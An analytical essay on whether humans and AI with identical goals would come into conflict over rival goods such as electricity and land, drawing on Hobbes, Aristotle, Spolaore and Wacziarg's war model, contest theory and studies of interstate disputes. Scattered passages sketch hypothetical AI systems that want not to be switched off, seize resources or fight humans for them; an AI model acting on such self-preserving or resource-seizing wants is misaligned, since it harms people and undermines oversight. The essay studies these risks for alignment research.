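# Can Identical Goals Between Humans and AI Increase Conflict over Scarce Resources?

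## What it means for humans and AI to share a goal

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, intentions or wishes. Much of the writing in this field assumes that an AI which wants what humans want will not come into conflict with them. Under the Asilomar AI Principles, which Iason Gabriel quotes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), designers of highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values throughout their operation. Aydin Mohseni writes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) that if the AI is perfectly aligned with human preferences, "then there is no conflict".

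The same idea also appears in reverse, when clashing goals are used to explain why conflict would happen. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes a future in which AI systems have goals that clash with humanity's, and the two compete for control of scarce resources. Clashing goals can be one cause of conflict without being the only one, so this scenario does not imply that there would be nothing to fight about without the clash. Goldstein himself looks for a remedy in institutions that would give AIs reason to cooperate with humans whatever the AIs' goals are.

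Still, the assumption is attractive because it turns a political problem into an engineering one. If giving AI the right values is enough, nobody has to work out property rights, treaties or a balance of power with a party that may become stronger than any human institution. The main alternative is to hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other, or because both live under the same law. Mohseni argues that this hope fails as AI grows more capable. An AI that no longer depends on human labour, and that humans cannot seriously hurt, has no reason to leave them as well off as before unless it cares about them. Shared values look like the one protection that would survive such a shift in power, though how much they protect humans depends on what "shared" means.

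### Goals, goods and conflict

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that writers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably for the thing to be aligned, so the terms need some care. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. If a person wants money in order to travel, the terminal goal is travel, or whatever they want from travel. The best-known reason for separating ends from means is the instrumental convergence thesis, which *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) sets out. It holds that very intelligent agents with widely different final goals would still pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, a machine built to cure diseases and a machine built to make paperclips both need electricity. Parties can therefore compete without sharing a terminal goal, and it is not yet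 clear whether sharing one would stop them.

Whether an AI system wants anything, as a person does, is a separate dispute. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) avoids it by calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Following the social sciences, it treats a goal as an ordering of outcomes from better to worse. Mohseni likewise makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems and considers what they reliably do. This approach is enough for a question about who ends up with which resources. Defining a goal as an ordering also provides a test that the ordinary phrase "wanting the same thing" does not. Two agents share a goal, in the sense that matters for peace, if they rank the possible outcomes in the same order.

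Some of those outcomes are divisions of a rival good, meaning a good that one user's consumption takes from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it, whereas her enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing from his. Electricity and land are rival like rice. A public good, such as a law or a stable climate, is one that everyone can enjoy at once, and economists usually add that nobody can keep others from enjoying it. A good that two parties share easily today may become rival when one of them multiplies its use, just as a lighthouse serves ten ships as well as one until there are so many that they get in each other's way.

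A resource is scarce when the parties together want more of it than there is. Only one person can use each breath of air, but air outdoors is not scarce because there is enough for everyone.

Two sides compete when more for one means less for the other. They are in conflict when either spends resources to take something from the other or deny it to them. For example, the owners of two data centres on a crowded grid compete when both want the last available megawatt, and they come into conflict when one starts paying to have the other cut off. War is the most extreme form of conflict. Goldstein defines it as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. He points out that most conflicts never become wars, because fighting uses up resources that both sides would rather keep.

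### Two meanings of "the same goal"

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of how a shared desire makes people enemies. When two men desire the same thing and cannot both enjoy it, he wrote, "they become enemies", and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Both mainly want to stay alive, and they are roughly equal in ability, so each has about as much hope as the other of getting what he wants. In Hobbes's argument, the men come into conflict because they are alike, and they need not hold different values.

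Besides competition for gain, Hobbes lists two other causes of quarrel: diffidence (the distrust that leads people to strike first for safety) and glory (the concern for reputation). He also used "war" more broadly than Goldstein does, for the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight. His evidence for such readiness in peacetime was that people lock their doors at night and their chests even when at home. By the definition above, a lock is already a minor form of conflict, since its owner has spent something to deny the contents to others. But Hobbes moves quickly from a thing that two people cannot both have to enmity between them. Two people who want the same loaf can cut it in half, though Hobbes's men have no common power over them that could hold each to the division.

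In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant argued against philosophers who thought that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everybody has it. He replied that if everybody acted on that desire, the result would be the extreme opposite of harmony, because each person's will has a different object, his own welfare, which agrees with other people's only by accident. He illustrated this with a joke about King Francis I of France, who is supposed to have pledged to the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both wanted Milan, and they went to war over it repeatedly.

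Aristotle drew this distinction more exactly some two thousand years before Hobbes. In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people are of one mind only when they think of the same thing "in the same hands". Citizens who all want Pittacus to rule their city are of one mind, provided that Pittacus is willing too. The rival captains in the *Phoenissae*, Euripides' play about two brothers who each claim the throne of Thebes, are in a state of faction, although both want the throne. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that even bad people can be like-minded if they desire the same things in such a way that both can get them. Two parties who want the same thing can therefore avoid the conflict Hobbes described if there is enough for both, or if both want it to go to the same place.

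The rival captains have self-referring goals. A self-referring, or indexical, goal mentions its holder, as in "that I rule" or "that I have energy". Two agents can word such a goal identically and want opposite outcomes. The citizens who favour Pittacus have an impersonal goal, which is about the world and does not mention its holder. Agents who share an impersonal goal rank outcomes alike if they agree on the facts. The quickest way to tell the two kinds apart is to replace every "I" with a name. "That I have energy" becomes "that the AI has energy" when the AI holds it and "that the humans have energy" when humans do, so the two goals differ, while "that fewer people die" does not change.

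AI researcher Alex Turner imagines two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee. Their reward functions, the rules that score what each agent does, are identical, but the agents compete for the coffee because each scores only for what it drinks itself. In another of his examples, two agents called Ogre and Giant are both rewarded for gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. Each could achieve more if the other were not there using up resources, and they cannot both rule. Turner has since warned against treating a reward as the trained system's goal, because a reward adjusts a system during training and the system may not end up pursuing it. His examples therefore show how identical goals can lead to conflict, but not what goals any particular trained system will have.

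Many human wants refer to the person who has them: I want to be safe, I want my children to do well, and I want nobody to switch me off. If a designer copied these wants into a machine word for word, "I" and "my" would refer to the machine, and it would want safety for itself. It would have human values in the everyday sense, perhaps very exactly, but by Aristotle's standard it would be a rival, like the captains in his example, because it would want for itself what people want for themselves.

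Under most definitions of alignment, an AI should want a person's preferences to be satisfied, rather than want the same things for itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the common view that an AI system is aligned with a single person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose proposals are covered in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), likewise wants machines to seek to satisfy human preferences instead of pursuing goals of their own. If a person wants coffee, an AI of this kind wants that person to have it, so both goals are met when the person gets the coffee.

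When the shared goal is impersonal for both sides, it matters little who holds the resource. Suppose humans and an AI both want to minimize deaths in an epidemic and have 10 units of electricity to allocate. Each unit would save two lives at a human-run hospital or three in the AI's search for a vaccine. Electricity is still a rival good, since a unit used for the search is unavailable to the hospital. But both parties would send all 10 units to the search, or to the hospital if the figures were reversed. They could still argue over whether the figures are right.

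### How much each side cares about the other

Few people are as selfish as Hobbes's two men or as impartial as the parties in the epidemic. Most care about others to some degree, and one number can express the degree. Let the concern weight, *w*, be how much an agent values a unit going to the other side, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a unit for itself). Treat humanity as a single party, as Mohseni does in most of his model, and let *h* be the share that goes to humans and *a* the share that goes to the AI. Then:

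- utility of humans = *h* + *w* × *a*
- utility of the AI = *a* + *w* × *h*

The two lines have the same form, so in one sense the parties have identical goals at every value of *w*. They now have 10 units of energy to divide.

| Concern weight | All 10 to humans | 5 units each | All 10 to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | humans 10, AI 0 | humans 5, AI 5 | humans 0, AI 10 |
| *w* = 0.5 | humans 10, AI 5 | humans 7.5, AI 7.5 | humans 5, AI 10 |
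| *w* = 1 | humans 10, AI 10 | humans 10, AI 10 | humans 10, AI 10 |

The two sides rank the divisions in exactly opposite orders at *w* = 0, and still do at *w* = 0.5, although someone who counts a stranger's gain as half of his own is generous by most standards. Less is at stake at *w* = 0.5, however, because the gap between a side's best and worst outcomes shrinks from 10 to 5. In general, moving one unit from the AI to the humans raises human utility by 1 − *w* and lowers the AI's by the same amount. That amount reaches zero only at *w* = 1, where each side's utility is the total, *h* + *a*. The two self-referring goals then become a single impersonal one, to have as much energy as possible in use, regardless of who uses it.

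Concern below 1 can still prevent conflict, although the two sides continue to compete. Suppose one side could be certain of seizing all 10 units but would destroy *c* of them in doing so, and the alternative is an even split. Seizure gives that side a utility of 10 − *c*, and the split gives it 5 + 5*w*, so it does better by seizing only if *c* is less than 5 × (1 − *w*). With no concern for the other side, it would accept the loss of almost 5 units to get the rest. At *w* = 0.5 the limit falls to 2.5 units, and at *w* = 1 seizure leaves it worse off if even a small amount is destroyed.

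These figures assume that the tenth unit is worth as much to its owner as the first. If each further unit is worth less, the disagreement shrinks more gradually. Suppose the value of a share is its square root. At *w* = 0.5, each side would want to keep 8 of the 10 units, so together they would claim 16. At *w* = 0.9, each would want about 5.5, so together they would claim about 11, and at *w* = 1 both would prefer an even split. A party that values each further unit less therefore needs much less concern for the other to avoid serious conflict. Mohseni reaches a related result for AI with insatiable goals, meaning that as the AI's capability grows, additional resources become worth ever more to it relative to their worth to humans. In that case, the AI's alignment must approach perfection for humans to stay as well off as they were before AI.

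What Mohseni calls perfect alignment lies beyond the top of the scale used here. The AI in his model gives a weight of 1 − α to its own goal and α to the human payoff. Equal weights, α = 1/2, correspond to *w* = 1, and α = 1/3 corresponds to *w* = 0.5. Perfect alignment is α = 1, where the AI gives its own goal no weight. Mohseni is right that this means no conflict, but only because such an AI has no competing wants. His remark does not show that an AI with human-like wants of its own would avoid conflict. He also cautions that a figure such as α = 0.9 is meaningful only relative to a choice of units, and the same is true of *w*. When both sides want energy, they share a unit, but there is no equally obvious unit for comparing human welfare with whatever an AI is trying to produce.

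The dispute over the division ends even if only one side has a weight of 1. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) likens the usual alignment proposals to altruistic games in which only one player is altruistic, because the AI is supposed to pursue human goals while humans take no account of the AI's. If the AI has a weight of 1 and the humans have a weight of 0, the humans want all 10 units and the AI is indifferent to the division, so there is no conflict. This depends entirely on the AI's weight staying at 1.

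### Two senses of "aligned"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, observed that an AI could fit this definition for two quite different reasons. It may be cooperating with the operator for mutual benefit, as an employee does for a wage. Or it may share the operator's values and want the outcome for its own sake. Barnett thinks alignment through shared values is much harder to achieve, because a slight mismatch in values may lead to very different results when a powerful system pursues them single-mindedly.

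Cooperation does not require the same values. Barnett's example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. A human could hire it, and it could do the job properly and spend its wages on paperclips. In the terms used above, *w* is 0 on both sides, but the two still cooperate for as long as the exchange benefits both, which it may stop doing. Mohseni stresses that a bargain guarantees each party only what it would get if the bargaining broke down. For humans facing a much stronger AI, that could be less than they had before the AI existed.

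Having the same values does not guarantee cooperation either. If the values are self-referring, the parties are like Francis and Charles, and neither is trying to do what the other wants. Barnett clearly means something closer to an impersonal goal, since his AI intrinsically wants what the operator wants. But even an impersonal goal gives an AI a reason to bring about a certain state of the world, which is different from a reason to follow instructions or keep an agreement. In the epidemic, an AI that was sure of its vaccine search would want the hospital's electricity in order to save the same people the hospital was trying to save. If the hospital's managers did not believe in the search, they would refuse to give up the electricity.

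## When similar wants collide: rival goods and public goods

The tastes of two agents with self-referring goals usually overlap only in part, so it helps to know how much the risk of a fight rises as the overlap grows. In *War and Relatedness*, the economists Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013) modeled this for states to explain their finding that closely related populations go to war with each other more often.

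They introduce the model with two people in a room that contains a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. If one person prefers chicken and the other prefers ham, each takes the sandwich they want. If both prefer chicken, they may fight over it. The room also has a television, which both can watch without spoiling each other's enjoyment. People with the same taste put on a show they both like, while people with different tastes may fight over the remote control. Similar tastes can therefore cause conflict over rival goods, like the sandwich, but help people agree on public goods, like the television.

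### Fighting over a rival good

In the model, one state holds a prize, such as a city or a stretch of land, and a second state wants it. The prize is equally likely to be type A or type B, and each state prefers one type. Holding the prize is worth *R* to a state that prefers its type and *R* × (1 − *d*) to a state that does not, where *d* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the type matters. If *R* is 100 and *d* is 0.6, the prize is worth 100 to a state that prefers its type and 40 to a state that does not.

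The second state moves first and can either leave the prize with its holder or issue a challenge. If challenged, the holder either hands the prize over or fights. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by *c*, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the two states' combined military strength. To isolate the effect of tastes, Spolaore and Wacziarg assume that the states are equally strong. Each then has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff from fighting is half the prize's value to it, minus *c*.

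If *c* is 25, a state that prefers the prize's type expects to gain 25 from fighting (50 − 25), while a state that doesn't prefer it expects to lose 5 (20 − 25). War breaks out only if both states expect to gain.

| Who prefers the prize's type | Holder expects from a fight | Challenger expects from a fight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 25 | War |
| Only the holder | 25 | −5 | No challenge, and the holder keeps the prize |
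| Only the challenger | −5 | 25 | The holder hands the prize over |
| Neither | −5 | −5 | The holder hands the prize over |

In the bottom row, the challenger does not want to fight either, but it can foresee that the holder will give way, so it can get a prize worth 40 without fighting. The two states compete in all four rows, since only one of them can have the prize, but they come into conflict only when both prefer its type.

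Tastes decide the outcome only when the cost of war falls within a certain range:

½ × *R* × (1 − *d*) < *c* < ½ × *R*

In the example, the range is 20 to 50. If war cost each side more than 50, neither type of prize would be worth fighting for, and if it cost less than 20, the states would fight over both.

Within the range, two states with identical tastes fight whenever the prize is of the type they both prefer, so the chance of war is 1/2. If their tastes are independent, the holder and the challenger each prefer the prize's type with probability 1/2, so the chance that both do is 1/4. Identical tastes therefore double the risk. The factor is two because there are only two types. With ten equally likely types, the chance of war is 1/10 for identical tastes and 1/100 for independent ones, so identical tastes multiply the risk by more when there are more types of things that agents could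 want.

Most pairs of populations fall somewhere between identical and independent. Spolaore and Wacziarg assume that populations inherit their tastes imperfectly. An ancestral population splits in two, and each half later splits in two again. At every split, each new population keeps its parent's taste with some probability between 1/2 and 1, and otherwise switches to the other type. Populations with the same parent are siblings, and those that share only a grandparent are cousins.

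Suppose the probability of keeping the parent's taste is 0.8. Two siblings have the same taste if both kept their parent's (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or if both switched (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total probability of 0.68. War also requires the prize to be of the type they both prefer, so their chance of war is half of 0.68, or 0.34.

Each cousin is two steps from the grandparent and has the grandparent's taste with probability 0.68, which includes the case where two switches cancel out. Two cousins therefore have the same taste with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.56, and their chance of war is about 0.28. The gap between siblings and cousins is modest because even fairly reliable inheritance loses much of the resemblance in two steps.

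### Fighting over a public good

In an appendix, Spolaore and Wacziarg replace the city with a public good, such as a policy that applies to everyone, and let whoever controls it choose its type. If both sides prefer type A, each gets 100 no matter who is in charge, so neither gains by taking control. If they prefer different types, the side in charge gets 100 and the other gets 40. Control is then worth an extra 60, and an even chance of winning it is worth 30. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 25, both would rather fight than accept the other's choice. In general, they fight if their tastes differ and *c* is less than ½ × *d* × *R*, where *c* is each side's loss from fighting (25 here), *R* is the payoff from its preferred type (100), and *d* is the share of *R* it loses under the other type (0.6).

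The chance of a fight over a public good is therefore the chance that tastes differ. With the same figures as before, the two kinds of good compare as follows.

| Relation between the two sides | Chance of the same taste | Chance of a fight over a rival good | Chance of a fight over a public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tastes | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Siblings | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Cousins | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
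| Independent tastes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016), in *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict*, apply the same reasoning to groups in general.

The reversal depends on the power to choose the type. If the side without control merely enjoyed some of the benefits, there would be less reason to fight, but similar states would still be more likely to fight than dissimilar ones. Many goods are of this mixed kind, such as a port that one state runs and the other state's ships can also use. In a more general version of the model, a share δ of the benefit reaches the side that is not in control, and two sides with the same taste stop fighting once δ exceeds 1 − 2*c*/*R*. In the example, that threshold is one half, so capturing the port is not worth a war if the other state's ships get more than half of its benefit.

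Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, distinguish public from private prizes in a theory of conflict between groups within a country. When the prize is public, such as political power or religious dominance, a losing group suffers more the further the winner's preferred policy is from its own. When the prize is private, such as oil revenue, the losers do not care who won, so in this theory similar groups are neither more nor less likely to fight over it than dissimilar ones. This differs from Spolaore and Wacziarg's result because oil revenue is useful to any group that gets it, while the city in their model suits some states better than others.

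Esteban and colleagues also note that victory usually brings both kinds of prize, since a group that captures the government makes the laws and spends the revenue. Agreement about public goods may even make a rival good, such as land, more tempting. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016), in the published version of *War and Relatedness*, add that rulers have more to gain from conquering people similar to their own, because the new subjects will disagree less with them about government and policy.

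### Different tastes leave room for trade

Agents who want different things can also make each other better off by trading. Suppose two agents each have 5 units of energy and 5 units of land. The first values a unit of energy at 2 and a unit of land at 1, while the second values energy at 1 and land at 2. Each agent's holdings are worth 15 to it. If the first trades all its land for all the second's energy, each agent's holdings are worth 20 to it.

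If both agents valued a unit of energy at 2 and a unit of land at 1, no swap could benefit both. Each would give up a unit of energy only for at least 2 units of land, and the other would give at most 2, so any trade they agreed to would leave both no better off than before.

Agents with identical tastes can still gain from trade if they start out with different things or are good at producing different things. For example, if one had all the energy and the other had all the land, and each wanted some of both, they would trade. But when two agents have similar holdings and abilities, a difference in tastes is the main reason left to trade.

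Trade also reduces the temptation to seize what the other side has. An agent that took everything would have 10 units of energy and 10 of land, worth 30 to it. With identical tastes, it would gain 15 over what it started with, so it would accept losses of up to 15 to seize everything. With different tastes, it could get 20 by trading, so seizure would bring only 10 more. But an agent that could seize everything while losing only 3 would still do better by seizing than by trading.

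### Equal valuations raise the cost of a contest

Spolaore and Wacziarg treat the cost of fighting as fixed. In many disputes, the parties decide for themselves how much to spend on lawyers, lobbyists or weapons, and how much they spend depends on how much they want the prize. The standard model of this is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In the version that Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, uses as his opening example, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, and neither side gets its money back. If the sides value the prize at *V*₁ and *V*₂ and spend *x* and *y*, then on average:

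- side 1 gets *V*₁ × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*
- side 2 gets *V*₂ × *y*/(*x* + *y*) − *y*

In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own spending alone. Each keeps spending until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected winnings. For side 1, this happens when *V*₁ × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, and for side 2 when *V*₂ × *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives *x*/*y* = *V*₁/*V*₂, so a side that values the prize four times as highly spends four times as much. Together they spend:

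*x* + *y* = *V*₁ × *V*₂ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂)

If both sides value the prize at 100, each spends 25. Together they waste 50, half the prize's value. If one values it at 100 and the other at 25, they spend 16 and 4, so the waste falls to 20.

Some of that fall occurs because the second side wants the prize less. Two sides that each valued it at 62.5, the same combined value as 100 and 25, would waste about 31. By that comparison, the inequality itself accounts for about 11 of the 30 units saved. Contests waste the most when both sides value the prize highly. Two sides that each valued it at only 25 would waste just 12.5, even though they wanted it equally.

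Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, shows that it also matters whose valuation rises. When the less eager side comes to want the prize more, both sides spend more. When the more eager side comes to want it even more, that side spends more and the other spends less. If an AI with little interest in farmland came to want it as much as the human owners do, both the AI and the owners would therefore spend more on the dispute.

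Unequal valuations also cause a loss because the prize may go to the side that values it less. In the contest with values of 100 and 25, that side wins one time in five. The prize is then worth 75 less than it would have been to the other side, so the loss is 15 on average. Adding the 20 in wasted spending gives a total loss of 35, still less than the 50 lost when both sides value the prize at 100.

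The winner could sell the prize to the side that values it more, but *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) shows that the prospect of a sale changes the contest. The less eager side fights to receive the sale price and the more eager side fights to avoid paying it, so their stakes are equal, and together they spend half the price. If the price is 40, they waste 20, and the total loss falls from 35 to 20. If the price is 90, they waste 45, which is more than they would lose without the option to trade.

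### Land, electricity and law between humans and AI

Land fits Spolaore and Wacziarg's model well because different plots suit different uses. A windy plain beside a power line may be ideal for a data centre, while people would rather live in a mild river valley. An AI that only wanted room for its machines might take the plain and leave the valley alone. An AI with human tastes that it wanted to satisfy for itself would want the valley too. Spolaore and Wacziarg suggest a similar pattern among humans. Populations that inherited both the ability to digest milk as adults and the skill of raising cattle may have cared more about pasture than others did, and fought over it for that reason.

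Electricity is different because almost any user can use it, so *d* is close to 0. If *d* were 0.1, a block of electricity worth 100 to a side with the ideal use for it would still be worth 90 to a side without one. Tastes would then matter only if a fight did between 45 and 50 of damage to each side. If it did less, the two sides would fight whatever their tastes. Giving an AI less humanlike tastes would therefore do little to prevent a dispute over electricity, unless it also reduced how much electricity the AI wanted.

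Shared tastes reduce conflict over public goods such as laws and climate policy. If humans and an AI want the same climate, neither has a reason to take control of climate policy from the other. Under the model, it is therefore better for an AI to agree with humans about public goods and differ from them about rival ones. An AI that simply copied human tastes would agree with humans about both.

However, the two sides must agree on the content of the policy. If humans and an AI each want "laws that protect my property", they want different laws. Climate policy also has a rival part, because somebody has to pay for cutting emissions and each side may prefer that the other does.

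Spolaore and Wacziarg expect fights over public goods to be more common between groups under the same government, while states mostly fight over territory and resources. AI systems run on machines inside human countries and use the same grids under the same laws as people, so in this respect they resemble a group within a country more than a neighbouring state. Spolaore and Wacziarg expect similarity to have no consistent effect within countries, because groups there fight over both rival and public goods.

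All the chances of war given above also assume that the two sides are equally strong. When the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs 25, a side with less than a one-in-four chance of winning does better to give up the prize. If humans had a one-in-ten chance against an AI, they would lose 15 on average by fighting for a piece of land, so they would hand it over, which counts as peace in the model.

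A Tullock contest between unequal sides has a similar result. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues describe models in which one side's spending counts for more than the other's. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100 and each unit the AI spends counts for as much as nine units spent by the humans. Each side then spends 9, so the waste falls from 50 to 18, but the average net gain is 1 for the humans and 81 for the AI. But the stronger side may hold back less than this model predicts. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) found the predicted drop in effort among weaker contestants but not among stronger ones.

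The states in the basic model also don't care about each other. Suppose instead that each counted the other's gains and losses *w* times as much as its own. When both prefer the prize's type, fighting would be worth 25 × (1 + *w*) to each, and letting the other have the prize would be worth 100 × *w*, so they would fight only if *w* were below 1/3. If *w* were higher, the holder would rather hand over the prize than fight for it, but the challenger would still demand it as long as *w* was below 1. Moderate concern on both sides would therefore prevent the war but not produce a fair division, because the prize would go to whichever side demanded it.

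The states in the basic model also cannot make a deal. War leaves each with an average of 25, while an even split of the prize would give each 50, so both have good reason to negotiate. When Spolaore and Wacziarg add bargaining in an appendix, war remains possible, and it becomes unavoidable if attacking during the talks gives a side a large enough advantage.

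## Do similar states and armed groups fight more?

Spolaore and Wacziarg's model predicts that populations with similar tastes will fight more often over land and other rival goods. Nobody knows what every population has wanted over the past two centuries, so researchers test this with measurable proxies such as common ancestry, religion, language, survey answers, votes at the United Nations or folk tales. Their findings on whether similar states fight more often depend on which proxy they use.

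Most of this research uses data from the Correlates of War project, which records military disputes between states since 1816 and grades each by how far it escalated. The top grade is a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths. In the studies of ancestry and folk tales below, a conflict means at least a show of military force. This is much narrower than the definition above, which also includes spending money on sanctions, spying or propaganda to take something from another state.

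### States with common ancestors

Spolaore and Wacziarg used genetic distance to measure how closely populations are related. Geneticists calculate it by comparing how common the variants of certain genes are in two populations, using genes that natural selection does not affect. These genes change at random and at a fairly steady rate, so the difference indicates how long ago the two populations separated. Of the 42 populations in the data, the Danes and the English are the closest, and the Mbuti of central Africa and the people of Papua New Guinea are the furthest apart.

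Neutral genes serve only to estimate how long ago two populations separated, since they do not themselves make people want land. The assumption is that populations that separated more recently have also inherited more of the same habits and tastes. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite some support for this from Europe, where Desmet and colleagues found that genetically closer populations gave more similar answers to 430 survey questions about norms and values.

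The 2013 version of the study covers 13,175 pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001. Only 744 ever had a conflict, and 275 ever had a war. More than half of the pairs that went to war were in the most closely related quarter. Ten were in the least related quarter, and seven of those included South Africa. South Africa counts as distant from Europe in the data because most of its people are African, although the quarrels behind those wars were mainly between European powers and its white elite.

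Related populations also tend to live near each other, and nearby states have more to fight about and less far to send an army. Before accounting for geography, one standard deviation more genetic distance (a typical difference between pairs) is associated with a 69% lower chance of ever having had a conflict. The figure drops to 24% once Spolaore and Wacziarg control for the distance between the countries, shared borders, access to a common sea, colonial ties and several similar factors. These percentages are relative to the average chance of 5.65%, so a 24% reduction means a chance of about 4.3%. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the same difference in genetic distance is associated with a chance of conflict in any single year about 8.5% below the average.

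Past wars could also have made populations more closely related, because conquerors settle in the countries they conquer. To deal with this, Spolaore and Wacziarg used the genetic distance between the populations that lived in each country in 1500, which wars after 1816 cannot have changed. The estimate rose from 24% to 37%. They think it rose because the older populations are easier to match to countries, which removes some error from the measure.

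The pattern is also stronger in Europe, at 38%, although Europeans are all fairly closely related and most live within reach of each other's armies. It also holds among pairs of non-European countries and in the years after the Cold War. Democracies are less likely to fight each other, as are countries that trade a lot, but more closely related countries still fight more at any given level of trade and democracy.

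Some of the results fit the explanation based on tastes less well. Among countries that share a border, there are signs that the pattern reverses, with closely related countries fighting less. This may be chance in a small sample, because neighbours make up only about a fifth of the pairs that ever had a conflict. But neighbours also have the most land to dispute. Relatedness does not affect how severe a conflict becomes once it has started.

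The 2013 paper also separates disputes over territory from disputes over another country's regime or policies. The model implies that similar states should fight more over territory, which is a rival good, and less over policy, which is closer to a public good. In the data, related states fought more over both. Spolaore and Wacziarg note that disputes over policy usually involve control of resources too, which might explain this result. Another possible explanation, which they gave in 2009, is that related populations interact more and therefore develop more disputes over common issues. In the version published in 2016, they emphasize similar tastes and the rewards of ruling people like oneself, and they report support for both in conflicts over natural endowments and in changes of territory, including decolonization.

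### Shared religion, shared language and votes at the United Nations

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006), in *Identity and Conflict*, found that disputes were more likely between two states from the same civilization, such as the Western or the Islamic, than between two states from different ones. The chance of a dispute in a given year was 1.2% for a pair from the same civilization and 0.4% for a pair from different ones. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had predicted in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations, and 63% of disputes did involve states from different ones. But 84% of all pairs of states belong to different civilizations, so such pairs have fewer disputes than their numbers would suggest.

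Similar states might fight more because they have more contact, just as family members quarrel more than strangers because they see more of each other. To allow for this, Gartzke and Gleditsch compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2001 that were the same distance apart and had the same level of trade, democracy, wealth, relative power and alliance ties. Two states with the same main language still had 53% higher odds of starting a dispute, and two with the same main ethnic group had 37% higher odds. Two with the same main religion had 32% lower odds. States that shared all three were more likely to have a dispute than states that shared none.

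The result for religion averages very different cases. Compared with pairs of states with different religions, two mainly Christian states had fewer disputes, two mainly Muslim states had somewhat more, and two mainly Buddhist states had about two and a half times the odds of a dispute. There are few Buddhist states, and several are neighbours in Southeast Asia, so that figure is weak evidence about Buddhism itself. Still, if a common faith brought peace by itself, all three kinds of pair should have had fewer disputes.

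Gartzke and Gleditsch suggest that states can be "too similar", because similar states often want a position that only one of them can hold. The governments in Beijing and Taipei have each claimed to be the true China, and several Arab governments have competed to be the legitimate voice of the Arab world. These goals are self-referring, like those of the rival captains at Thebes, and both sides value the position because they share a culture.

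States also compete over particular people. Gartzke and Gleditsch estimate that during the Cold War, two neighbouring states with different religions had about a 0.9% chance of a new dispute each year. The chance rose to 3.5% if the largest religious, linguistic and ethnic group in one state was also the second largest in the other. In such pairs, a government may feel entitled to protect or rule people across the border, as many Romanians feel about Moldova.

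Votes in the UN General Assembly are the closest this research comes to a direct record of what governments want for the world. States vote on matters that affect many countries, such as disarmament, decolonization and human rights, and most resolutions give nothing to the states that vote for them. Gartzke and Gleditsch added to their analysis an index of how similarly two states vote, available up to 1996. A one-point rise in the index was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a dispute. With the index included, pairs of Christian states were no more peaceful than other pairs. They conclude that a shared religion reduces disputes only where the states that share it have developed a sense of community.

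This fits the part of Spolaore and Wacziarg's model that deals with public goods, where agreement removes a reason to fight. But governments already on bad terms have a reason to vote against each other, so the votes may partly reflect existing hostility. A state may also vote with a powerful friend whose aid it needs, whatever it thinks of the resolution.

### Different values and different folk tales

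Bove and Gokmen (2017), in *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*, reached the opposite conclusion from the studies of ancestry and ethnicity. They thought earlier work was wrong to sort states into categories. For example, it recorded only whether two countries shared a main language, which made Spain as distant from Portugal as from Japan. Bove and Gokmen used five continuous measures for the years after 1950. Two compare the grammar and other features of languages, two combine scores for national culture (such as how readily people accept hierarchy), and one uses World Values Survey answers about religion, authority, tolerance and similar topics.

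By all five measures, culturally distant states were more likely to have a dispute, although the effect for official languages was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the other four, Bove and Gokmen report that a one-unit rise in distance is associated with an increase in risk of between 11% and 129% of the yearly average. A unit means something different on each scale. On the measure of widely spoken languages, for example, it is the whole distance from identical languages to languages with no feature in common. Converted roughly to a rise of one standard deviation, the increases are between 9% and 13% for three of the measures and about 44% for the values survey.

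The survey figure is the least reliable. It comes from 4,568 yearly observations of pairs of states, while the language measures have about 200,000. The surveys date from 1998 to 2006, and living through a war may change how people answer questions about authority and outsiders. The result for widely spoken languages disappeared when Bove and Gokmen used a simpler statistical model. Cultural distance had no effect on whether a dispute escalated once it had begun, and Spolaore and Wacziarg found much the same for ancestry.

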